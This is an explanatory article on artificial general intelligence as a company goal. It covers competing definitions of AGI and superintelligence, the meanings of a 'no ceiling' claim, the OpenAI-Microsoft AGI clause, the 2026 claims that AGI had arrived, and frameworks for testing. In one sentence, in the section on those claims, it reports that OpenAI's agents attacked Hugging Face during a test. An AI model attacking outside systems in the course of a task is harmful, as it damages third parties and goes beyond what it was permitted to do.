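# Artificial general intelligence as a company goal, and the claim that it has no intelligence ceiling

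## AGI, superintelligence and the meanings of "no ceiling"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical AI that would match or exceed people across most cognitive tasks. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, gives much the same definition and warns that other definitions differ. Several companies have made AGI their stated goal. Fortune (2026) put the combined market value of the leading ones at more than $1 trillion, and added that some computer scientists avoid the term because they think nobody can define or measure AGI.

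The goal of building AGI often comes with the claim that AI has no intelligence ceiling, so progress will not stop when machines match the most capable people. "No ceiling" can mean at least four things, and some could be true even if others are false.

### Narrow and general systems

Most AI systems have been narrow. IEEE's explainer *Artificial general intelligence* gives translation, protein structure prediction and game playing as examples of narrow tasks. A system trained for one of these may do it very well but be unable to apply what it learned to other tasks. A general system can apply knowledge and skill from one kind of problem to another without new training for each.

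Generality (how many kinds of task a system can do) is separate from performance (how well it does each one). Musser illustrates the difference with two examples in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026). A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but useless at everything else, and making it faster would not make it more general. The first large language models were barely articulate, but they would attempt almost anything a user could express in words.

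Generality also comes in degrees. Ben Goertzel, who did more than anyone to spread the term AGI, concedes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general, because every system solves some kinds of problem better than others.

Much of the disagreement over whether AGI already exists comes from confusing the two dimensions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language". He reasons that predicting the next word requires grammar and much knowledge of the world, so a model that does this well can attempt an open-ended range of other tasks. People with brain damage can lose the use of words and still do mathematics or play chess, but Agüera y Arcas thinks language models have no such clean division between language and reasoning.

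Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet; it would learn better than people do while reading less. Goertzel, who has been using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, said it does only what he could do himself, but faster. Agüera y Arcas is talking about breadth, Goertzel about performance compared with an expert's, and Bach about how efficiently a system learns, which neither breadth nor a test score measures. All three could be right about the models they are discussing and still disagree about what to call them.

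### Where the term came from

The idea that machine intelligence would not stop at the human level is as old as the term "artificial general intelligence". Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used the term in his 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that could replace a human mind in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. He did not require them to be conscious. He thought that merely reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing human capability, because a machine does not tire and its owners can copy it without twenty years of schooling.

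Gubrud's usage did not spread. A few years later, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at and above human level, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not especially like it, but he liked the alternatives less. Ray Kurzweil's "strong AI" implied that everyone else's systems were weak, and philosophers already used the phrase for a claim about whether machines have minds.

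Accounts differ slightly on the dates. Goertzel places the exchange in "2002 or so" and the book's publication in 2005. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper co-authored by Legg, dates the coinage to 2001 and cites the book as a 2007 publication. It adds that Legg did not know of Gubrud's work.

As Burnell and colleagues quote it, the book defines an AGI as a system that has a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, can solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and can learn to solve problems it did not know about when its makers built it. This definition focuses on learning and sets no human benchmark, whereas Gubrud's was based on whether a machine could take over a person's work.

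Companies took up the goal later. OpenAI wrote AGI into its charter in 2018 and defined it in terms of economically valuable work, which is closer to Gubrud's definition than to the book's. METR lists Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek among the other companies that have said they intend to build AGI. The term's meaning drifted as more people used it. Agüera y Arcas complained to Musser that many people who now say AGI mean something superhuman, or else something conscious. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

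### From AGI to superintelligence

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that outperforms people across nearly all cognitive tasks. The important difference between definitions is which people it must outperform. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed "Levels of AGI", which rate systems on both generality and performance. The top level, "Superhuman", requires a system to outperform 100% of skilled individuals. A later report from the same company sets a higher threshold.

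*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) identifies three points on a single continuum of machine intelligence.

They use AGI to mean a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Current models already exceed people at many things, so the first system to meet this standard would already be superhuman at many tasks, and its weakest areas would determine when it qualified.

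ASI is a system that exceeds large groups of human experts in virtually every domain of human activity. Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably beat them, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The 2010 cut-off matters because people become more capable as their tools improve, and without it the experts could in principle build an ASI first and have it solve the problem for them. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not count as ASI however good they are, because each works in a single domain. One ASI might consist of millions of copies of a model working in parallel.

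Those two points are far apart. A system that matched experts in everything but surpassed them in nothing would be well past their AGI and well short of their ASI. A forecast of "superintelligence" therefore means little unless the forecaster specifies the threshold.

Universal AI is the theoretical end of the continuum. It is an agent with the highest possible score on a formal measure of intelligence that averages performance over all computable tasks, giving more weight to simpler ones. No computer can run it, so real systems could only approach it.

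### How today's models are made

Developers start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage, pretraining, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The training software then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the one that actually came next would have received a higher probability. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right answer. This is about 0.7 for a probability of 50% and about 4.6 for 1%, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily.

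The software repeats this over an enormous amount of text; Genewein and colleagues mention collections of three trillion fragments. The network picks up chemistry and French without anyone programming them in, because predicting the next line of a chemistry answer, for example, requires some chemistry.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics or programming problem, and a scoring procedure rates the result. The software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This score replaces human-written text, which was the standard in pretraining. It may reflect whether a program passes its tests or whether a human or automated judge prefers one answer to another.

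Both stages use compute, the amount of calculation needed to train or run a system. Over the past several years, performance has often improved with parameters, data and compute along approximate power laws. Under such a law, each tenfold increase in compute reduces the prediction error that more compute can remove by about the same proportion. Model size alone does not determine performance. Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind language model, outperformed larger models that had too little training data for their size.

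Researchers also use the term effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. If a new method reaches the same result with a third of the computation, effective compute triples. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors, 1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for larger spending and 3 for better algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to roughly tenfold a year. They stress that each factor is uncertain, so the product is even more uncertain.

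Developers can also use compute after training, when the model is answering a question. They can let it write out a long chain of reasoning before giving a final answer, or have it produce many answers and select one. Neither method changes the model's parameters, but both can produce much better results than a single quick reply from the same model. A model's test score therefore depends partly on how much compute the tester was willing to use.

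The recipe has known weaknesses in continual learning (continuing to acquire knowledge and skills after training), very long tasks and robust planning, according to Genewein and colleagues. Whether more of the same recipe will fix them is an open question.

### Four claims inside "no ceiling"

Someone who says that AI has no ceiling might mean any of the following:

- There is no human ceiling: AI does not stop improving because it has reached the level of the best people.
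- There is no mathematical ceiling: a formal measure of intelligence has no highest possible score.
- There is no physical ceiling: energy, matter, the speed of light and the difficulty of computation set no limit on how intelligent a mind can be.
- There is no practical ceiling: data, money, energy, research effort and regulation will not limit what people actually build.

Telescopes show how much these meanings differ. The naked eye can distinguish two points of light about a sixtieth of a degree apart. The Hubble Space Telescope, with a mirror 2.4 metres wide, can distinguish points roughly a thousand times closer together. Telescopes have no human ceiling because the eye's limits don't apply to a mirror.

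Telescopes do have a physical ceiling. Light spreads out when it passes through an opening, and the smallest angle a telescope can resolve is about 1.22 λ/D, where λ is the wavelength of the light and D is the width of the mirror. At a given wavelength, finer detail needs a wider mirror, and the amount of matter available to make one is finite. The practical ceiling is far lower. The European Southern Observatory studied a telescope with a 100-metre mirror and settled on one of 39 metres, largely because of cost and complexity.

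There is also a trivial mathematical ceiling, because the angle cannot fall below zero, but it depends on the choice of measure. If astronomers scored the same telescopes by one divided by the angle, the scale would have no upper limit.

The claims also differ in strength. Anyone who denies a practical ceiling must also deny a physical and a mathematical one, because people cannot build what physics rules out, and no physically possible system can beat the top score on a measure that has one. Denying a human ceiling is a much weaker claim, since it requires only that improvement can continue past the best human performance. A machine's win over a champion is good evidence against a human ceiling on that task, but it is not evidence for or against the other three claims. AI progress could also stall below human level in some field for lack of money or data, which would not show that a human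 ceiling exists.

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if collectives of AI systems count. But they also list hard limits from physics, logic and the theory of computation, and say that nobody can reliably forecast today where the capability ceiling will be.

The claim that AI can always get better is compatible with a maximum level of intelligence. The sequence 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on rises forever but never reaches 1. Systems that approached Universal AI from below could likewise keep improving without ever passing a fixed top score.

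A task ceiling is the best result that any agent, however intelligent, could get on a particular task. For example, if the task is to say whether a point of light is one star or two, once a telescope separates the pair, a sharper telescope gives the same answer. In noughts and crosses, perfect play guarantees at least a draw, and a patient child can learn it, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against that child. If people and machines level off together at a task like this, the result can look like a human ceiling, but it is caused by the task and doesn't show how the two would compare at chess or chemistry.

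## What AI companies mean by AGI

The companies trying to build AGI disagree about which people a system has to outperform, and at which tasks. OpenAI measures AGI against human work. Google DeepMind researchers have used two different standards in little more than a year, and Anthropic prefers a different term. Several other companies say they are building superintelligence, but most don't say how to tell whether a system qualifies.

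### OpenAI's definition

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that such a system must be capable across many kinds of work and must do that work without a person directing every step. A model that could answer any professional's question perfectly, but only when asked, would meet the first requirement but not the second.

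OpenAI does not say how to measure "most" work, and the choice of measure can decide whether a system counts as AGI. In a group of 100 workers, for example, 60 might earn $30,000 a year for tasks that an AI system does better, while the other 40 earn $90,000 for tasks that it does worse. The system would outperform people in 60% of the jobs, but those jobs would account for only a third of wages ($1.8 million of $5.4 million). The definition also doesn't exclude physical work, so a system that could do every office job might still not qualify in an economy with enough nurses, cooks and builders.

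The work a system must do to meet the definition also changes over time. When software takes over a task cheaply, the price of that task tends to fall, and more of the economy's value ends up in work that machines still do badly. A system that would have met the definition in the economy of 2018 might not meet it in an economy that had already adopted the system.

OpenAI has also used a looser definition. Its 2024 page *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This definition has no requirement about work or autonomy, so a system that only chats with users could qualify.

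One of the Charter's promises depends on how AGI is defined. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details are left to case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The Charter doesn't specify who judges how close a rival is to AGI.

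In *Our principles* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, kept AGI in the company's mission but used the term only twice, compared with twelve times in the Charter. He neither defined it nor repeated the Charter's promise to stop competing. He expected instead that OpenAI would sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) describes the new document as less concerned with the future and more with the present.

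### Google DeepMind's two standards

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI. It addresses "Exceptional AGI", a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues set their standard at the median person. Both standards come from the company's "Levels of AGI" scale. The 2026 standard corresponds to the "Competent" level, and the 2025 standard is two levels higher.

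Among 100 professional translators, a system at the median would beat about 50, and an "Exceptional" one would match or beat 99. The comparison group also matters. Most people can't translate Finnish at all, so even a poor translation program would beat the median person but lose to the median translator. Genewein and colleagues describe their standard as the median individual, while the percentiles on the "Levels" scale refer to skilled adults, so Genewein and colleagues' AGI could be easier or harder to reach depending on which description a reader uses.

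The two papers probably differ mostly because they have different purposes. Shah and colleagues were preparing for dangerous capabilities they thought could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they had reason to plan for a very capable system. Genewein and colleagues wanted a starting point for discussing what comes after AGI. They think it matters little exactly where the AGI threshold sits, as long as superintelligence is clearly beyond it. Both are research papers, not official company statements of what Google will count as AGI.

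### Anthropic, and the companies aiming at superintelligence

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers AGI an imprecise term associated with science fiction and hype. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote about "powerful AI" instead. He meant a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer as a remote worker would, and can work on a task by itself for days or weeks. Its owners could run millions of copies, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. Anthropic used a similar description in a March 2025 submission to the White House, and expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027.

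One copy of the model Amodei describes would roughly match DeepMind's "Exceptional AGI". Millions of copies working together on a problem would come closer to what Genewein and colleagues call superintelligence, so Amodei's term covers much of the range between the two.

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote in a July 2025 letter that he wanted to bring everyone "personal superintelligence", an assistant that helps people pursue their own goals. He said rivals instead wanted central control of a superintelligence that would automate all valuable work. He discussed who should direct the system but did not specify how capable it would have to be.

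Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed a "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025. He wanted systems that far surpass people on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, while people keep limits on the systems' autonomy. A system that surpassed every doctor at diagnosis and did nothing else could fit his proposal, but Genewein and colleagues would classify it with AlphaFold, as superhuman in a single domain.

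Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, is named after its only planned product. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever described a system like an extremely able student that would not know every job at the start but could learn any of them. That description is closer to the definition in Goertzel and Pennachin's book than to OpenAI's.

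Elon Musk founded xAI to "understand the universe", and in 2024 he defined AGI as AI smarter than the smartest human. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called AGI the company's goal without specifying a threshold for it. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain to come but only a starting point, and that the final goal was a superintelligence that could improve itself and surpass people.

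| Developer | Goal | Whom the system must match or beat | At what |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Charter | AGI | "Humans" | Most economically valuable work |
| Google DeepMind, Shah and colleagues | Exceptional AGI | 99% of skilled adults | A wide range of non-physical tasks |
| Google DeepMind, Genewein and colleagues | AGI | The median person | Most cognitive tasks |
| Anthropic | Powerful AI | Nobel Prize winners | Most relevant fields |
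| Meta | Personal superintelligence | Not specified | Helping users with their own goals |
| Microsoft | Humanist superintelligence | Human experts | Particular problems, such as diagnosis |
| Safe Superintelligence | Safe superintelligence | Not specified | Learning any job |
| xAI | AGI | The smartest human | Not specified |
| DeepSeek | AGI | Not specified | Not specified |
| Alibaba | AGI, then superintelligence | People in general | Not specified, but including its own improvement |

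Only the Google DeepMind papers give a percentile. A system could meet the median standard but fall short of nearly every other standard in the table, so two companies could each announce "AGI" by their own definitions for models of very different ability.

### AGI as a contract term

For almost seven years, the meaning of AGI also mattered commercially, because Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the public wording of the companies' agreement back to 22 July 2019. OpenAI said then that it needed a lot of money for computing power, and that building a product, the obvious way to raise it, would change the company's focus. It planned instead to license some of its "pre-AGI" technology to Microsoft.

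The clause excluding AGI from Microsoft's licence fitted OpenAI's mission, since it kept a single investor from owning rights to AGI. But it also gave the two companies opposite interests in when AGI was declared. An early declaration would free OpenAI's most valuable technology from the licence, while Microsoft would gain from every year of delay. In describing its corporate structure, OpenAI said that its own board would decide when AGI had been reached.

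The companies apparently wanted a firmer definition. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) cites December 2024 press reports, rather than a published contract, about an agreement signed in 2023. Under the reported agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. The paper calls this threshold a stark departure from the Charter.

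A profit figure is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but it doesn't measure how general a system is. A very successful advertising system could reach the figure without being general, while a fully general system that its owner gave away would not reach it. Applying the figure also still takes some judgement, because someone must decide whether systems "can" generate profits that they have not yet generated.

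In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if AGI arrived earlier, so much less depended on the panel's decision than had once depended on the board's. The decision still affected revenue sharing and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods. The panel would have made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI for its own benefit, but its members would still have needed a definition of AGI to apply.

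The arrangement lasted six months. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement that it said would simplify the partnership and give both companies more certainty. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026), it was at least the third revision since the start of 2025. iClarified's *Microsoft and OpenAI Revise Partnership, Remove AGI Clause and Exclusivity* (2026) states that the amendment eliminated the AGI clause. Willison wrote, slightly more cautiously, that the clause "appeared to end".

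The rest of the amendment covered ordinary business terms. Microsoft stayed OpenAI's primary cloud provider, but Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, reports that OpenAI could now offer all its services through any cloud company. PPC Land's *Microsoft and OpenAI rewrite the deal* adds that Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue.

Once the clause was gone, OpenAI executives could say that AGI had arrived without putting Microsoft's licence in question, and one of them said so four months later.

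### The claims that AGI has arrived

Altman's public position had already shifted considerably. Spider's Web's *Twórca ChatGPT odpływa. „Nie odkryliście mojego geniuszu”* (2025) covered a December 2025 podcast interview in which he suggested that AGI might already have "whooshed by" without anyone noticing. He proposed discussing superintelligence instead, meaning a system that would do better than the best person as a country's president, the head of a global corporation or the director of the largest research laboratory. He thought that was still a long way off. AGI was also far off by the reported contractual measure. Spider's Web puts OpenAI's revenue at about $20 billion a year at the time, with an accounting loss of $12 billion in the latest quarter.

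Altman later told *Forbes* that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days afterward, according to techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, he said he had meant this as a spiritual statement, not a literal one, and that AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs. In the spring of 2026, Brockman also described AGI as still to come, telling Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the debate about how far text models could go was over because "it is going to go to AGI".

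In July Altman said that the singularity had arrived. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) uses the word for the point at which AI surpasses people, and quotes an expert who denied that a recent security breach proved the singularity had arrived. In that breach, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Genewein and colleagues explain that a singularity, strictly speaking, is growth so fast that it would become infinite in a finite time, but that people now use the word loosely for any rapid take-off. An attack by many agents may be good evidence of hacking ability, but it does not show either kind of singularity.

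In August Altman told *TIME* that before the end of 2026 OpenAI would have a system he would consider AGI, according to Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026). The forecast relies on Altman's own judgment of what counts as AGI, and OpenAI could meet it without putting the system on sale. Mark Chen, who leads OpenAI's research, estimated that the company had covered about 80% of the distance to AGI. Infobae points out that this is an internal estimate and that no scale exists for measuring it.

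Altman's own criterion in the interview was invention. He expected Astra, then unreleased, to be OpenAI's first model able to "invent new things" in a meaningful way, and he thought this ability was especially close to AGI. His criterion is quite different from the Charter's because most paid work involves no invention. A system could discover new mathematics and still be worse than people at running a shop or doing the accounts. Another system could do those jobs better than people without inventing anything.

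Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, days before the Astra launch, Altman called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and at best an irrelevant marketing term. The day before the launch, he told Axios (2026) that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon".

Brockman ended the launch briefing on 3 September with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* reports that he thought people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that he said "it might be about this model". He added, "For me personally, I do think we're there".

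Accounts differ on whether OpenAI made the same claim. Franzen (2026) writes in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that OpenAI itself believes Astra likely marks the onset of AGI, but Business Standard reports that the company did not formally claim this in its launch materials. According to Blick's *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne*, Brockman avoided the question when journalists asked whether OpenAI had now officially declared AGI. He said that AGI was not a sharply defined, mathematically measurable threshold, and he told the *Financial Times* that it was more of a mission term, almost a spiritual concept.

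This looks like a personal opinion that OpenAI's president, Brockman, gave at an official company event. It is not a declaration by OpenAI that Astra meets the Charter definition. Brockman argued that one system now solves hard scientific problems and also does ordinary office work through the same software that people use. This is a reasonable argument for breadth, but the Charter also requires the system to outperform people at most valuable work. Blick notes that OpenAI published no single result at the launch that would settle whether it does. Blick also complains that nobody can refute a claim about AGI while AGI remains a feeling.

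Also in September, Huang said that AGI had arrived. This was even further from a declaration by an AI developer, because Nvidia sells chips to the companies that train the leading models and had no Charter of its own to test the claim against.

On 1 December Altman spoke about OpenAI's next models at an Amazon Web Services conference, where Amazon was announcing an expanded partnership with OpenAI. TechRadar's *The rate of change has really been astonishing* (2026) quotes him as saying they would be "like the smartest thing in the universe", and ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) gives the wording as "the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe". Neither report quotes him calling them AGI. Taken literally, the phrase describes something smarter than any person, which is well beyond the median standard of Genewein and colleagues. But he was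 predicting the abilities of unreleased models, and he didn't say what "smartest" meant or how anyone could test it. It is also unclear from the remark whether he thought his August forecast had come true.

### Whether AGI is a useful goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues had warned in 2025 about loose claims like these. They want AI researchers to stop treating AGI as the field's guiding goal, and they list six traps they think talk of AGI makes worse.

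The most basic problem is an illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word and assume they share a goal. This makes bad science more likely, because nobody can design an experiment that would refute a vague claim. For example, researchers must show that a test of "language understanding" really measures understanding before they can count a high score as evidence of it. The same is true of tests of intelligence, and psychologists have never agreed on what intelligence means.

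Another trap is to present a choice of values as a technical matter. Someone has to decide which abilities count towards intelligence and which kinds of work matter, and the answer depends partly on what sort of society they want. OpenAI's definition favours paid work, so unpaid care for a parent, for instance, does not count, however hard it is to do well.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also describe a "goal lottery", in which a field adopts goals because of incentives or luck. They borrow the idea from research on hardware, where the availability of chips suited to parallel processing helped neural networks prevail over other methods. They think that money and prestige do more than scientific merit to explain why the field adopts an economic definition of AGI and pursues record benchmark scores.

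One paper uses the term "generality debt" for relying on a flexible tool to put off hard decisions. Engineers normally test a product under the conditions in which customers will use it. If a company advertises a system for any task in any environment, there are no normal conditions, so it is hard to say what a proper test would be. The paper lists at least eight meanings of "generality" in the literature, including the variety of tasks a system can perform, the variety of data it can take in, and its success on problems absent from its training.

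The last trap they describe is exclusion. Training the largest models costs more than universities can afford, so a few companies set the direction of research for everyone, while people from other disciplines and the communities affected have little say. They recommend pursuing many specific goals instead of one general goal, sharing computing resources more fairly among different approaches, and giving outsiders a larger role in choosing the goals.

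They take seriously the reply that researchers should simply define AGI better. The "Levels of AGI" scale, for example, could become something like the standard levels for self-driving cars. They admit they can't rule this out, but they answer that a single unifying goal conflicts with having many goals, and that AGI has become so loaded with hopes and fears that no careful definition will prevent hype.

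The events of 2026 support the complaint about vagueness quite well. The claimed harm to science is harder to establish, because the position paper does not compare fields that pursued one grand goal with fields that did not. General models have also progressed rapidly since the paper was written, which at least shows that a vague goal does not prevent a company from building capable systems.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, objects to the idea of generality itself. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, quotes him as saying that there is no such thing as AGI, because "human intelligence is nowhere near general". People are good at what human life has required of them and poor at many other things. Yampolskiy concludes that human-level AI and AGI are different targets, and that researchers are wrong to use the terms interchangeably.

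In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Judah Goldfeder, LeCun and two co-authors argue that AI should specialise. They propose aiming for systems that can learn to exceed people at any important task and can also fill gaps where people have no ability. They see no reason to copy the particular human mix of strengths and weaknesses.

This argument works better against the word "general" than against what the companies are building. OpenAI and Google DeepMind use "general" to mean roughly as broad as people, which is a coherent target even if people are specialists on some larger scale. Breadth also has commercial advantages. Franzen explains that developers would otherwise need a dedicated connection for each application an AI system uses, whereas OpenAI designed Astra to operate browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person does. The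 proposal and the companies' plans also overlap, since a system that could quickly learn any important task would meet most definitions of AGI.

The companies have several reasons for keeping the goal. In *Our principles*, Altman writes that AI will give people more capability and agency than steam engines or electricity did, and that new science could greatly improve the quality of life. He adds that power should not end up with a few companies that control superintelligence, and he wants as many people as possible to have "truly general AI". Whether AGI fulfills these hopes depends as much on how companies and governments distribute it as on how capable it is.

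OpenAI also gives a reason for building AGI itself instead of leaving it to others. According to the Charter, the company must be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI affects society, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. *Planning for AGI and beyond* adds that OpenAI's best safety work has come from working with its most capable models. But every developer can make the same argument. If each of them must be in front to make AGI safe, the result is the competitive race that OpenAI warns against in the Charter.

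Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind see no fundamental obstacle that would hold AI at the human level, and they want safety methods ready before more capable systems arrive. Planners can prepare for these systems without agreeing on what to call them, as long as they specify which abilities matter.

The companies already have narrower goals of the kind that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend. According to Infobae, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told *TIME* that one of his research aims is to automate the work of an AI researcher. This goal is still ambitious, but outsiders could give such a system a research problem and compare its results with a person's.

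## How researchers test for AGI

AGI is harder to test than a narrower goal such as automated research, because it covers many abilities, and researchers have to decide which ones count and how to combine them. Test results can also be misleading. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* gives the example of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do mathematics but was responding to nonverbal cues. Similarly, a model can seem clever because its training data contained the answers. It can also fail a test of an ability it has, for example because it can't see a diagram clearly.

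### The "Levels of AGI" grid

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scale is a grid of generality and performance. Its performance levels compare a system with people who are skilled at the task:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | About as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
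| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd explains that skilled people are the right comparison because employers hire specialists for most jobs, so beating a person picked at random isn't very interesting. He says a 2025 update of the scale still rated the best models as "Emerging AGI", and in early 2026 he thought they had not yet reached "Competent".

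The scale gives exact percentiles but no list of tasks to measure them on. It refers to a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as planning and judging one's own work. Suppose a system is at the 95th percentile on 80 of 100 tasks and at the 20th on the other 20. It would be an "Expert AGI" if it had to reach a level on most tasks, but not even "Competent" if it had to reach the level on nearly all of them.

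*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) adds that any comparison with people also depends on the conditions. A mathematician with a computer and a free week can solve problems that they couldn't solve in an hour with a pencil. The scale helps people specify what kind of AGI they mean, but it doesn't specify how to test for it.

### Ten domains and one total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) replaces the "wide range" of tasks with a list. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. The list is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together.

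The framework has ten domains worth 10 points each. Each domain is divided into smaller parts. Mathematics, for example, consists of arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, worth 2 points each. Testers check the abilities by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the exact questions, but it also means two testers can give the same model different scores.

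| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from vision and hearing, and two came from the parts of working memory that involve images or several senses at once. These 12 points reflect the kinds of input and output the model could handle. Most of the other 18 came from better reading, mathematics and reasoning.

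Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth, but they say other weights would also be reasonable. Moderate changes to the weights don't affect the total much. If long-term memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine domains shared the remaining 80% equally, GPT-5 would score about 51%. If testers left out hearing and speed, it would score 60%.

A bigger problem is that adding the scores together can hide a missing ability. A system that is perfect in nine domains but has no long-term memory storage gets 9 × 10 + 0 = 90%, the same total as a system that scores 9 out of 10 in every domain. But the first system could not remember a colleague's name, yesterday's meeting or a correction from the week before, so after a year in a job it would know no more about that job than it did on its first day.

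Other ways to combine the scores would give the two systems different results. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, gives the second system 90% and the first zero. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, which fits a geometric mean better than the sum they use. They acknowledge that the total can be misleading, give the example of a 90% system with "amnesia", and recommend reporting the score for every domain.

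The missing memory matters less if other abilities can make up for it. Developers already give models very long inputs, such as a whole codebase, so the models can work with information they never learned. They also connect models to search tools. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They think long inputs require too much computation and are too unreliable for work that builds up context over days or weeks.

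Todd expected that a newer model, GPT-5.4, would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, if it had software for working as an agent, but he doubted that it would reach 100% in every domain. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% is not an estimate for the models of late 2026.

It is also unclear how real people would score. The 100% mark represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, and many university graduates would lose points on calculus.

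### Whether AI abilities share a common factor

A single total score makes more sense if the abilities it combines are correlated, as they are in people. Someone who does well on one kind of mental test usually does better than average on others. Psychologists call the common factor in these scores *g*, or general intelligence, but they disagree about whether one mental capacity causes the correlation or *g* only summarises it.

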